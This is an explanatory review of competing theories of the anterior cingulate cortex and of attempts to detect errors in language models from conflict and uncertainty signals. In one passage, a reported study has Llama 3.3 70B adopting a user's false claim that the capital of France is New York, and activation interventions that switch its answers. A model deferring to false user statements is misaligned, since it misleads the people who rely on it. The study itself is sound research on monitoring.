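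*The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) points out that effort can also make an outcome more valuable. Someone might enjoy a crossword because it is hard, and would get nothing from copying out the answers. A model in which effort only lowers an outcome's value would predict that nobody does a difficult crossword for fun. *Cognitive Control Models Based on Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Shi, Fei and Guo, 2025) recommends that models of control include the rewards of effort.

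### Why would thinking be costly?

The extra energy used in concentrating seems too small to explain why people avoid demanding tasks so consistently. *Motivation dynamically increases noise resistance by internal feedback during movement* notes that brain scans show higher metabolism during complex tasks. But according to *Integrated control of non-motor and motor efforts during perceptual decision-making*, the brain's total energy use appears to change only slightly during mental work.

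Kurzban and others proposed that the cost of control is an opportunity cost, the value of whatever else a person could be doing with the same mental resources. *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* explains that, on this view, fatigue is a signal to switch to something more worthwhile. The cost should then depend on the alternatives, so a dull task should feel harder next to a phone than in an empty room, even though it would use about the same energy. Kool and Botvinick suggested instead that mental leisure is valuable in itself, so a person who concentrates gives up some of it even when no other task is available.

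Another explanation is that tasks interfere with one another. Naming a colour and reading a word aloud both use the parts of the brain that produce speech, so a person can't do both at once. *Cognitive Reserve?* describes Shenhav's version of this idea, in which control is limited because overlapping pathways would otherwise disrupt one another, rather than because the brain runs out of energy. The overlap also lets people apply what they learn in one task to others that use the same representations. On this account, the cost of control comes partly from the shared representations that make this generalisation possible.

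*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* derives a cost of control from the way its model makes plans. The model starts with a default pattern of behaviour and penalises departures from it, which makes planning easier. Reading a word is close to the default, so the penalty is small, while naming the ink colour incurs a larger one.

More than one of these explanations could be right. *Toward a Rational and Mechanistic Account of Mental Effort* (2017), a review by Shenhav and others, described the source of the cost as unclear. *Wagers for work* adds that researchers don't know which parts of working memory and control are the most costly. Researchers therefore can't yet measure the cost term in the EVC equation independently, and usually have to infer it from the behaviour they want to explain.

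### Learning the value of control

Calculating EVC exactly would also take a lot of computation. If a person can do either of two Stroop tasks at any of three strengths, there are six possible control signals, and each can lead to a correct answer or an error, which makes 12 possibilities. If each possibility led to a different situation with the same number of choices, looking five trials ahead would mean considering 12⁵, or 248,832, sequences. The brain would need a probability and a value for each sequence, and it would have to finish before the person made the habitual response. Shenhav and colleagues left open how neurons might approximate this calculation and how much effort the calculation itself would take.

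Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues (2018), in *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*, proposed that people learn to predict the value of control from experience. They drew on rational metareasoning, a framework from computer science for deciding which computations are worth doing. For a single control signal of intensity *c*, their prediction is:

LVOC(*c*) = *w*₀ + Σₖ *w*ₖ*f*ₖ + *vc* + Σₖ *u*ₖ*f*ₖ*c* − Cost(*c*) − *w*ₜ*T*

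LVOC stands for the learned value of control. Each *f*ₖ is a feature of the situation, such as whether the word is BLUE. The weights *w*₀ and *w*ₖ describe how good the situation is regardless of control. The weight *v* is the general benefit of more control, and *u*ₖ is the additional benefit when feature *k* is present. *T* is the response time, and *w*ₜ is the value lost for each unit of time. If BLUE is usually printed in a different colour, the model learns a positive *u* for that feature and applies more control when the word appears.

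After each trial, the model compares its prediction with the actual reward and costs, then adjusts its weights. It also tracks how uncertain each weight is. To choose a control signal, it randomly draws two plausible sets of weights, averages them and picks the intensity they predict will be best. Early draws vary widely, so the model tries different intensities, but its choices become more consistent with experience. Each choice requires combining only a few learned numbers rather than searching through thousands of possible futures.

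Lieder and colleagues tested the model against five published experiments. In one, by Lin and others, people searched for a T among Ls, and during training the T was always inside a green circle. They became faster, then slowed down when the T began to appear in other circles. The model reproduced this pattern even though the researchers had not fitted its learning to the data, but they did use the same experiment to set the time needed to check each location.

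Bugg and others tested whether such learning transfers to new stimuli. People named animals in pictures with animal names printed over them. The printed name was usually wrong for some species and usually right for others. When new pictures appeared with the wrong name, people responded faster to the species whose printed name had usually been wrong. Memory for particular pictures can't explain this, and the model predicted it because the new pictures shared features with the old ones.

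The model's fit was less impressive in other respects. In a flanker experiment by Braem and others, people responded 27 milliseconds faster on easy trials after a rewarded easy trial than after a rewarded hard one, but the model predicted a difference of 7 milliseconds. Lieder and colleagues also had to assume that, apart from any payment, a correct answer was worth between 1.6 and 18 cents to participants, depending on the experiment. Their model did better than two simpler learning models, but in the Stroop and flanker tasks those models could only switch control fully on or off. They did not compare their model with Schmidt's explanation, in which people learn the responses themselves.

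Bustamante, Lieder and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Overexert Cognitive Control in a Stroop Task*, tested a more surprising prediction. Because the model adds up the values of separate features, it should make mistakes when a combination of features means something different from each feature alone. Thirty people saw colour words in mismatched ink and chose on each trial whether to name the ink colour or read the word, and only one choice earned points. They first learned that naming the ink colour earned points when certain ink colours or certain words appeared. The researchers then paired those colours with those words and rewarded reading instead.

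If the colour and the word each add 3 points to the predicted value of naming the ink, the model predicts 6 points for the combination, when the true value is zero. People made the same mistake, often naming the ink although reading the word was easier and paid more. The mistake was more common in groups that had kept seeing trials where only one of the two features was present and naming the ink paid. Laziness or fatigue would have produced the opposite error, so this result is better evidence for the model than people making too little effort would be.

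However, participants may have learned only which task went with each colour or word, without estimating the value of control. To separate these possibilities, an experiment would need to vary how much effort the tasks required while keeping the same associations. Lieder and Bustamante's studies also modelled behaviour and did not measure brain activity, so even if people learn the value of control, these results don't show that they use the ACC to learn it.

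## Which account does best when they are tested against each other?

The three theories often all predict that the ACC will be more active when a task is harder, so researchers can separate them only with tasks where their predictions differ. The main attempts have used decisions about rewards instead of Stroop or flanker trials.

### Foraging value or difficulty?

In 2012, Kolling and others used fMRI to scan people as they chose whether to accept an offer or give it up and search among alternatives, much as a foraging animal chooses whether to eat what it has found or look elsewhere. ACC activity rose with the average value of the alternatives, called the search value. The researchers proposed a fourth account of the ACC, in which it signals the value of leaving for something better.

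Shenhav, Straccia and others objected in *Anterior cingulate engagement in a foraging context reflects choice difficulty* (2014) that leaving can also be the harder choice. The table uses invented numbers to show the problem. The current offer is always worth 50 points, and difficulty is the negative of the gap between the two values, so the hardest choice scores zero.

| Search value | Difficulty | Difficulty if leaving feels 20 points worse |
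|---|---|---|
| 10 | −40 | −60 |
| 30 | −20 | −40 |
| 50 | 0 | −20 |
| 70 | −20 | 0 |
| 90 | −40 | −20 |

If an experiment includes only the first three rows, search value and difficulty rise together, so a region that responded only to difficulty would seem to respond to search value. With all five rows, the correlation between the first two columns is zero, but this doesn't solve the problem if people are reluctant to leave, as they tend to be. For someone with the reluctance in the last column, difficulty still has a correlation of about 0.83 with search value, and an experimenter who ignored the reluctance would not notice the correlation.

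Shenhav's group ran two experiments. In the first, difficulty accounted for ACC activity in Kolling's task once the researchers corrected for each person's reluctance to leave. In the second, some alternatives were far better than the current offer. ACC activity rose as the alternatives improved, then fell when leaving became the obvious choice. If the region tracked search value alone, its activity should have kept rising.

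Both sides restated their positions in 2016. In *Anterior cingulate cortex and the value of the environment, search, persistence*, Kolling, Wittmann and colleagues accepted that difficulty affects the ACC but denied that it explains everything the region does. They reported that search value and difficulty shared less than 2.5 per cent of their variance in the original experiment, but this figure depends on how one measures difficulty, which the two sides dispute. They also pointed to monkeys that performed a series of actions to earn a reward. The monkeys became faster and more accurate as they approached the reward, but many of their ACC neurons became more active.

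Kolling and colleagues suggested that difficulty effects are a by-product of comparing values. In their proposed network, one group of neurons represents searching and another represents staying, and each inhibits the other until one wins. The competition takes longer when the two values are close, so total activity late in the decision is related to difficulty even though no neuron signals it. When the choice is very easy, the competition may end too quickly for fMRI to detect any response to value, which could explain why Shenhav's group found none.

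The EVC theory's proponents replied that they had still found no ACC response to search value after leaving out the easiest choices. They argued that the ACC responds to how much control a choice requires, whether the person stays or leaves. They accepted that the region might also represent search value, but saw no evidence for it.

In another experiment that Kolling and colleagues describe, targets sometimes appeared in an unexpected place, and their colour showed whether later targets would appear nearby or whether this was a one-off. Suppose a person gives each of eight places a probability of 1/8. A target in any of them carries log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of surprise. The person's beliefs don't change if the colour indicates a one-off, but they change by about 0.6 bits (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence) if it leads the person to raise the probability of that place to 1/2. People responded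 more slowly to both kinds of unexpected target, but the ACC was active only when they had to update their beliefs. Neither time on task nor surprise alone explains this result. It fits the EVC theory more easily, because a one-off event gives people no reason to change what they do next.

Alexander and Brown's PRO model instead attributes the activity in the foraging results to surprise at the option chosen. This surprise is greater when two options are close in value, because the person half expects to choose the other one. Vriens, Vassena and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex*, conclude that the foraging task can't distinguish between the PRO and EVC accounts.

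### Choosing under time pressure

In *Testing competing models of dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* (2018, final version published in 2020), Vassena, Deraeve and Alexander designed a task for which they derived different predictions from the theories. Participants first learned the values of eight abstract images, worth from 10 to 80 points. During fMRI they saw two images on the left and two on the right, and had 750 milliseconds to choose a side. The computer then picked one of the two images on that side at random and awarded its points, so each side's expected value was the average of its two images. Twenty-two people did 160 trials each.

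The researchers simulated how ACC activity should change with the difference in value between the two sides.

| Account | Sides nearly equal | Moderate difference | Large difference | Shape of curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice difficulty | Highest | Medium | Lowest | Inverted U |
| EVC, published equations only | Lowest | Medium | Highest | U |
| EVC, if easy choices need less control | Low | High | Low | M |
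| PRO | High | Low | High | W |

The first EVC prediction follows from the benefit of choosing correctly. If both sides are worth 45 points, choosing carefully gains nothing, so control isn't worth the effort. If one side is worth 75 and the other 15, the right choice gains 60 points, but it is so easy that people hardly need control to make it. When the researchers accounted for this, the simulated control signal was strongest for moderate differences in value, where the choice mattered and effort could still improve it.

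The PRO prediction combines surprise at two moments, when the images appear and when the person responds. Each side is worth about 45 points on average over the whole experiment, so a side worth only 15 is surprisingly bad when it appears. This raises activity when the difference between the sides is large. At the response, the unfulfilled prediction is 0.5 if the person was equally likely to choose either side, but only 0.05 if they were 95 per cent likely to choose the side they did. This second surprise therefore raises activity when the sides are nearly equal.

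ACC activity followed the W-shaped curve. People were faster and more accurate when the difference was large, so neither errors nor time on task can explain the high activity at both ends. After people learned how many points they had won, activity also rose with the gap between the result and what they could have expected. Alexander and Vassena, in *The surprising role of anterior cingulate in motivated control*, called the support for the PRO model unambiguous and reported finding no brain region that matched their EVC prediction.

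The conclusion about the PRO model is stronger than the one about the EVC theory. Using settings from earlier work, the PRO model predicted an unusual curve, and that curve appeared in the data. But the EVC theory's original paper did not specify how effort improves a choice or how quickly its cost rises, so Vassena and colleagues had to supply those details. They tried nine combinations with the published equations and got a U-shaped curve each time. In 2020, the theory's proponents objected that the resulting model did not fairly represent their theory.

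### Did the task require control?

Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav (2026) developed this objection in *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* by reanalysing the behavioural data. Vassena's group had acknowledged that their EVC predictions were valid only if the task required control. To argue that it did, they used a drift diffusion model, in which evidence for one option over the other builds up until it reaches a threshold. The model's estimates suggested that people lowered the threshold on hard choices, as if pushing themselves to respond before the deadline.

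Ritz and colleagues reproduced this result but found that the model described people's response times poorly. It kept the threshold constant throughout a trial, whereas people facing a deadline often accept weaker evidence as time runs out. It also weighted both images on each side equally, but people gave about five times as much weight to the better one. For example, if one side has images worth 80 and 10 points and the other has images worth 50 and 40, both average 45. With the unequal weights, they feel like 68 and 48, so a trial that the researchers had classed as perfectly balanced would have been fairly easy.

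Allowing the threshold to fall during the trial improved a standard measure of fit by more than 1,100 points, and allowing unequal weights improved it by 119. With these changes, people no longer seemed to lower their threshold on hard choices and, if anything, seemed to raise it.

Ritz and colleagues then simulated the task with a network that could not adjust its threshold to the options. Like the response units in the conflict simulations, its two units gathered evidence separately and inhibited each other. When they analysed the simulated choices with a model like the original one, the estimated thresholds were again lower on hard choices. The original method could therefore detect this kind of control where none existed.

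This removes the main evidence that people used the kind of control Vassena's group had assumed, so the missing M-shaped curve is now only weak evidence against the EVC theory. The experiment still doesn't support the theory, however. Ritz and colleagues did not reanalyse the brain scans, and the W still needs an explanation. They suggest that it would fit any theory in which the ACC monitors both conflict and surprise, including EVC. Conflict would produce the middle peak, and surprise the rise at both ends. But the W is weak evidence for such a theory, because the theory could also have explained an inverted U as conflict alone or a U as surprise alone.

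The PRO result has uncertainties too. The imaging analysis also sorted trials by the simple average of each side's images, so its middle group probably included choices that participants found easy. Vriens and colleagues, one of whom led the original study, say that other researchers need to replicate the W-shaped pattern.

### A model that learns how hard to try

Vriens and colleagues argue that both theories are partly right. They used the Reinforcement Meta-Learner, a model introduced in *Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner* (Silvetti, Vassena and colleagues, 2018). This model learns from prediction errors, as the PRO model does, and chooses how much effort to apply, as in the EVC theory.

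One part of the simulated ACC chooses actions, and another chooses a level of "boost", which increases the output of two groups of cells in the brainstem. One group releases dopamine, which affects how the model learns from rewards. The other releases noradrenaline, which makes the model more likely to take demanding actions and improves its processing of information. Boost carries a penalty, so the model learns from experience when the improvement outweighs it. Choosing the level of boost is called meta-learning because boost also changes how the model learns.

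The researchers simulated three published tasks and compared the simulated activity with the published results. They did not scan anyone or refit the model to old scans.

In the time-pressure task, the model produced a W-shaped pattern by adding two signals. Expected value was highest for large differences, where choices were quick and took little effort. Boost was highest for small differences, where the model used it to speed up its response. To use invented numbers, if expected value were 2, 3 and 6 for small, moderate and large differences, and boost were 5, 3 and 1, the totals would be 7, 6 and 7. Adding the signals this way is close to the combination that Vassena and colleagues had considered in 2018 and rejected because they couldn't see what result would disprove it.

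The second task supports the new model better. People memorised one, four, six or eight words, waited ten seconds and judged whether another word had been among them. In the original study, Engström and others found that ACC activity rose steadily with the number of words. People were about equally accurate at every level, so harder trials should not have produced more surprising outcomes. In the simulation, boost rose with the number of words while surprise and expected value did not. Vriens and colleagues see this as a serious problem for the PRO model, but they tested it with their own model's surprise signal. The PRO model's own signal grows with response time, so it might also predict more activity if people answered more slowly when they had more words to check.

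The third task was foraging. Boost rose as staying and leaving became closer in value and then fell, which matches the results from Shenhav's group.

The researchers used the model's settings from earlier papers rather than tuning them to fit these results, but they had more freedom elsewhere. Because the model can't perform any of the tasks alone, they connected it to a drift diffusion model for the two choice tasks and to a memory network for the word task. They also simplified the time-pressure task to one image on each side and gave the foraging model a built-in preference for staying. They compared the ACC with value plus boost in the time-pressure task, but with boost alone in the word task, where expected value did not fit.

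The simulations also matched activity in other parts of the medial frontal cortex. Expected value matched activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes, and surprise matched activity in the midcingulate. The match in the ventromedial area is an advantage over the PRO model, which makes no prediction about it. But both patterns were already in the 2020 data, so the study did not predict them in advance.

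The explanation of the W also has a weakness, which Ritz's reanalysis exposed a year later. In the simulation, boost speeds up hard choices by lowering the decision threshold, but Ritz and colleagues could no longer find that adjustment in people. Without it, the peak in the middle would need another explanation.

### A Rorschach test?

In 2016, Ebitz and Hayden called the dorsal ACC a Rorschach test for cognitive neuroscience. The foraging dispute fits that description, because three groups interpreted the activity in similar scans differently. One inferred that it reflected the value of searching, another the difficulty of choosing, and a third surprise.

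Critics who object to excessive flexibility mostly target the EVC theory. Kolling and colleagues argue that it is often unclear which behaviour requires control. For example, a job-seeker might need control to turn down a decent offer and keep looking, or to accept it and ignore the other possibilities. If researchers can decide which choice required control after seeing the scans, the theory can explain activity in either case.

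The simulations by Vassena and colleagues show that the problem is real but limited. Their second version of the EVC theory has a setting for how strongly a difference in value drives the choice without any effort. One extreme produces an inverted U, the other a U, and the values between them an M. A researcher who chose the setting after seeing the data could therefore explain three of the four curves in the table. But no setting produced a W, so even this flexible version ruled out that curve. However, the theory's proponents did not accept this version as theirs. A fair test would require them to specify the cost of control, the benefit of control and the link to brain activity before anyone collects the data.

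The rival theories are also somewhat flexible in what they predict. Kolling and colleagues concede that their network could predict either more or less activity on difficult choices, depending on whether the winning neurons stop firing after the response. To apply the PRO model to the time-pressure task, its supporters had to decide which events people predict and how value affects those predictions. They stated these choices and released their code, so other researchers can check how much the W depends on those choices.

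### Does the region have one function?

Part of the disagreement may come from treating neighbouring areas as one. Kolling and colleagues report that difficulty has stronger effects in or just in front of the pre-supplementary motor area, while search value has its effect in the dorsal ACC. Beldzik and Ullsperger's results on conflict suggest a similar division.

Anatomy probably can't resolve the whole dispute, because Vriens and colleagues found that the areas reported in the time-pressure, memory and foraging studies overlap in the dorsal ACC. But this overlap doesn't show that the same neurons were responsible. In the time-pressure study, each measurement covered a cube of brain tissue 3 millimetres wide, and the researchers blurred the images over about 8 millimetres. At that scale, cells with different roles would look like a single area. Fu, Rutishauser and others found cells with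 different roles mixed together in recordings from people with epilepsy.

Recent recordings from rodents mostly show signals about value and learning. Seamans, White and colleagues (2024), in *Neural basis of cognitive control signals in anterior cingulate cortex*, recorded from rats that had to weigh the size of a reward against the wait for it. Groups of ACC neurons tracked the value of the levers on every trial, even though a rat could also do the task by favouring one lever. The researchers regard tracking these values as a form of mental effort, so the finding is consistent with both the EVC theory and the foraging account.

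In *Anterior cingulate cortex provides the neural substrates for feedback-driven iteration of decision*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied mice that had to respond to some sounds and ignore others. When the researchers changed which sounds led to a reward, individual ACC neurons combined the outcome of one trial with the value they represented on the next. We would expect this if the ACC uses outcomes to revise behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the ACC also sets the level of effort. The rodent ACC is also only roughly equivalent to the human dorsal ACC.

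Kolling and colleagues propose that these signals all help an animal decide whether to persist or change. This fits the finding that monkeys with ACC damage make poor use of past rewards. The most severe damage to both sides of the ACC can leave an animal or a person hardly acting at all, which would be a strange result if only a conflict detector were lost. But the proposal covers what the signals may be for, and it is broad enough to include conflict, surprise, effort and value without specifying which of them the region computes.

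### Where each account stands

Researchers broadly agree that the ACC carries information about the outcomes of actions and whether those outcomes call for a change in behaviour. They also agree that its activity usually rises when two options are close in value, but they disagree about why.

Conflict, or choice difficulty, explains the foraging results from Shenhav's group and the middle peak of the W. It can't explain why the ACC was also active when one option was much better and people chose quickly and accurately. Conflict has therefore failed as a complete account of the ACC, though it may still be one of the things the region represents.

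The PRO model did best in the only experiment designed to distinguish it from the EVC theory. Its supporters still have to explain why the ACC did not respond to one-off surprises and why ACC activity rose with the number of words to remember.

The EVC theory explains both results more easily, since one-off events call for no adjustment and longer lists call for more effort. But it hasn't yet succeeded in a direct test, and it can't until its proponents commit to a detailed prediction for a particular task.

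The foraging account has good support from recordings of value signals in animals, but the claim that the human ACC tracks search value separately from difficulty is still disputed. The Reinforcement Meta-Learner covers the widest range of results, but it needs a different add-on or combination of signals for different tasks.

The time-pressure task could also distinguish the PRO model from the Reinforcement Meta-Learner if researchers recorded brain activity with electrodes instead of fMRI. The PRO model predicts that activity for large differences rises when the images appear, while activity for nearly equal sides rises only after the response. The Reinforcement Meta-Learner predicts that both signals begin when the images appear.

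## Can conflict tell an AI system that it is going wrong?

The developer of a language model, unlike a neuroscientist, can compute conflict directly and check whether it is higher when the model is wrong. Researchers have looked for conflict in next-token probabilities, in disagreement among several answers to the same question, and in hidden activations that represent two rival answers at once.

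### Uncertainty about the next token

Next-token entropy, like conflict, is highest when the alternatives are evenly matched. Researchers usually average it over a whole response. In *REWIND* (2026), this average was 0.371 for wrong responses and 0.177 for right ones, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 0.746. *REWIND* also compared right and wrong responses to the same question. The wrong ones had the higher average on 88 per cent of questions, so differences in difficulty between questions don't fully explain the gap.

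The relationship between entropy and error can change with the software around the model. *AlphaDiana* (2026) tested one model, Gemma 4 31B, in several harnesses, the programs that let a model use tools. In ZeroClaw, wrong runs had higher entropy than right ones. In OpenCode, many wrong runs were long and had low entropy. An alarm tuned in ZeroClaw to detect high entropy would miss those errors.

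Entropy at the answer token is even less reliable. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight open models on five benchmarks. For one model, the AUROC of answer-token entropy ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 across the benchmarks. Althoubi also fitted a formula to predict correctness from six signals. For Qwen3 8B, a high answer-token probability raised the predicted chance of a correct answer when the model answered directly, but lowered it when the model reasoned first.

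The likely explanation is that the reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes it. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) interrupted models at several points in their reasoning and sampled eight answers each time. The answers varied less as the reasoning went on, and by the end they varied little, whether the final answer was right or wrong. The conflict formula from the Stroop simulations would also give a low value here.

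### Disagreement among sampled answers

A developer can also sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they differ. The table uses invented answers.

| Question | Four sampled answers | Entropy (bits) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra, Canberra, Canberra, Canberra | 0 | Right |
| Capital of Canada | Ottawa, Ottawa, Ottawa, Toronto | 0.81 | Mostly right |
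| Year a village church was built | 1871, 1884, 1879, 1902 | 2.00 | A guess |
| Capital of Turkey | Istanbul, Istanbul, Istanbul, Istanbul | 0 | Wrong |

Disagreement reveals the guess about the church but not the mistake about Turkey, because all four answers repeat that mistake. Taking more samples can reveal it only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. If the model answers "Istanbul" 90 per cent of the time, four samples will all be "Istanbul" 66 per cent of the time, and fifteen samples 21 per cent of the time.

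Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. They drew 15 samples for each wrong answer from four models and grouped the samples by meaning. When the samples varied, the entropy of the groups separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54. These low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since errors whose samples all agree can't show more disagreement than correct answers do.

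Using larger models doesn't solve this problem. Tan and colleagues compared nine models from 2024 with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

Reasoning also makes a model's mistakes more alike. Althoubi tested each of two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, which kept the weights the same, and sampled eight answers to each problem. Althoubi then measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model gives four wrong answers and three are identical, three of the six possible pairs match, so the probability is 0.5. This probability was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model on one set of maths problems, it rose from 0.297 to 0.487.

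Even so, agreement among answers was the best single signal in Althoubi's study. The entropy of the eight answers had an average AUROC of 0.828 to 0.879, depending on the model. This is compatible with Tan's results, because a good overall score can hide a group of errors that the signal can't detect. If a signal scores 0.95 on three quarters of the errors and 0.5 on the rest, its overall AUROC is about 0.84.

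A second model may not share an error that the first makes consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Comparing models therefore creates conflict where one model alone has none, but the system then no longer monitors only itself.

### Rival answers in hidden activations

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) measured conflict while a model was still reasoning. For example, they told it that the capital of France was New York, then asked, "What is the capital of France?" One version of the prompt told the model to trust its own knowledge if the user's statement contradicted it, and another told it to treat the statement as authoritative.

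They use "belief" to mean a representation of a possible answer that guides what the model writes, so a model can have beliefs in Paris and New York at the same time. To detect a belief, they copied the hidden activations from one point in the reasoning into a separate run of the model, with a neutral prompt that asked for a description. If the resulting text mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as present. They did this for many layers, and the share of layers in which an answer was present gave its strength, φ. The conflict between two answers at that point is

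*c* = φ₁φ₂(1 − |φ₁ − φ₂|)

and the score for a response is the average over all points in the reasoning. The product φ₁φ₂ is the same quantity as in the two-response conflict simulations, and the last factor lowers the score further when one answer is stronger. Two answers with strengths of 0.8 give a conflict of 0.64. Strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.018, compared with 0.09 for the product alone.

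The researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B on 300 questions and compared the lowest-conflict third with the highest-conflict third. When the prompt favoured the user, the model adopted the false answer in 39 per cent of low-conflict cases and 53 per cent of high-conflict ones. When the prompt favoured the model's own knowledge, it did so in 11 per cent of low-conflict cases and 7 per cent of high-conflict ones. Under both prompts, the model followed its instruction more often when conflict was high. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant (*p* = 0.039), although the fall from 11 to 7 per cent amounts to only four cases. A much smaller model, Qwen3 4B, showed the same pattern. Its rate rose from 28 to 41 per cent under the first prompt and fell from 35 to 30 per cent under the second.

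This looks like conflict recruiting control, but the causation could be reversed. A model that gives more weight to the instruction may discuss both answers at greater length, which would raise the measured conflict.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues showed that the beliefs affect the answer by altering the hidden activations. Adding the representation of the answer Llama had rejected moved its preference towards that answer in 79 per cent of cases, while random noise and unrelated activations did so about half the time. They then took cases where the model had originally given the true answer and strengthened both beliefs at once, without changing the text of its reasoning. The final answer switched to the false one in 10.3 per cent of cases when the prompt favoured the user, but in only 1.4 per cent when it favoured the model's knowledge.

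Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues argue that the model uses conflict to regulate how closely it follows the instruction, since the intervention was identical in both conditions. But the prompt that favoured the user had already brought the model closer to the false answer, so the same intervention could switch more answers without any monitoring. The researchers acknowledge that confirming a separate monitoring mechanism would require more analysis of the model's internals.

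The conflict score would also be hard to use as an alarm. The researchers knew both candidate answers in advance, but a developer usually doesn't. They also needed hundreds of extra runs for each position in the text. They tested whether conflict was related to following instructions, not whether it predicted ordinary mistakes.

### Stroop tasks for models

Psychologists' own conflict tasks are another way to look for monitoring, and models show interference on them. In *CogBattery* (2026), language models did a text version of the Stroop task, and their accuracy fell from 92.6 per cent on congruent trials to 55.5 per cent on incongruent ones, while people's fell from 97.6 to 92.5 per cent. The difference between models and people was smaller for models with at least 27 billion parameters. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) found lower accuracy on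 incongruent trials in every vision-language model it tested.

Interference alone is not evidence of monitoring, since the original Stroop network showed it before anyone added a conflict unit. Conflict adaptation would be better evidence. In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Hu (2025) gave 13 models images that each contained two colour words and asked for both ink colours in order. Twelve models gave the correct second colour a higher probability when the first word was incongruent than when it was congruent. The other model made no errors in any condition. The two words never shared a colour, so repetition could not produce the effect.

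Hu acknowledges a simpler explanation, which is that the first conflict may help only by making the task clear. If the first word is RED in red ink, the answer "red" is correct whether the task is to read the word or to name the ink. If the word is RED in green ink, the answer "green" shows that the task is to name the ink.

Hu also found a group of internal features in one model, InternVL 3.5 4B, that were more active for an incongruent word when the previous word was also incongruent than when it was congruent. In Botvinick's theory, a conflict detector should be less active in that case, because the first incongruent word has already increased control. The features behave more like the neurons in Sheth's surgical patients, which fired more after a hard trial.

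Switching these features off raised the error rate on the second word from 17.5 to 59.2 per cent after a congruent word, and from 2.5 to 20.8 per cent after an incongruent one. It hardly affected congruent trials. The features therefore help the model to name the ink despite the word. But the gap between the error rates after congruent and incongruent words grew from 15 to about 38 percentage points. If the features were the monitor behind conflict adaptation, switching them off should have made the gap smaller.

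### Separate monitors

Some developers have built a monitor into their systems instead of looking for one inside a model. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Webb and others, 2023) describes a planner in which one module proposes actions and another, called the Monitor, checks whether they are valid. The paper compares the Monitor to the ACC and other modules to other parts of the frontal lobes. The planner shares conflict monitoring theory's division of labour but uses a different signal, because checking an action against the rules requires knowing the rules, while the conflict formula needs no information about what is correct. *PsychoAgent* (2026), which writes competing pressures into the prompt of a single controlling model, describes its design as "ACC-inspired" only by analogy.

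*Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DS-MCM, a monitor that relies on uncertainty. It works with deep search agents, which answer difficult questions by alternating between reasoning and web searches.

The researchers reject raw entropy as an error signal because an agent should often be uncertain. When its sources disagree, its entropy should be high because it ought to consider several possibilities. Low entropy in that case may mean that it has ignored some of the sources. DS-MCM therefore compares the uncertainty of the reasoning with the uncertainty of the evidence.

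After each search, the system groups the five retrieved documents by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups, called the searching entropy (SE). It then calculates the average next-token entropy of the agent's reasoning at that step, called the reasoning entropy (RE). From the steps of past successful searches, the researchers fitted a straight line that gives the expected reasoning entropy for any searching entropy:

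expected RE = *a* × SE + *b*

They also calculated σ, the standard deviation of the differences between actual and expected values in those searches. The monitor raises an alarm when the current difference exceeds 2σ in either direction.

The table uses invented values of 0.3 for *a*, 0.2 for *b* and 0.1 for σ, so the alarm sounds when the difference exceeds 0.2.

| Documents | SE (bits) | Expected RE | Actual RE | Difference | Alarm |
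|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 | Yes |
| Three against two | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.50 | +0.01 | No |
| Three against two | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.20 | −0.29 | Yes |

A reasoning entropy of 0.50 is suspicious when the documents agree but normal when they conflict. An alarm based on reasoning entropy alone would treat both cases alike and miss the overconfident reasoning in the last row. The signal measures how far reasoning entropy departs from the level expected from past experience, so it is closer to the PRO model's surprise than to conflict.

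An alarm triggers a review by a second language model, which compares the current step with two similar steps from successful searches and two from failed ones. If the reviewer finds an error, it writes a suggestion for the agent's next step.

Sun and colleagues tested DS-MCM with three agents on four benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 57.0 to 63.2 per cent for Tongyi-DeepResearch, from 44.5 to 49.3 for MiroThinker and from 27.2 to 41.1 for Qwen3 30B. A critic model that reviewed every step raised these averages less, to 58.6, 45.2 and 34.8. It also increased running time by 12 to 22 per cent, compared with 3 to 7 per cent for DS-MCM.

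On one benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, they removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Version | Tongyi | MiroThinker | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 51 | 21 | 5 |
| DS-MCM without the memory of past searches | 53 | 23 | 23 |
| DS-MCM without searching entropy | 57 | 24 | 25 |
| Full DS-MCM | 62 | 26 | 29 |

Without the memory of past searches, the monitor hardly helped Tongyi. Detecting the problem was therefore not enough, and most of that agent's improvement depended on what the reviewer could learn from similar cases. Searching entropy added between two and five points. The benchmark had only 100 questions, so any one of these differences could be due to chance, but all three are in the same direction.

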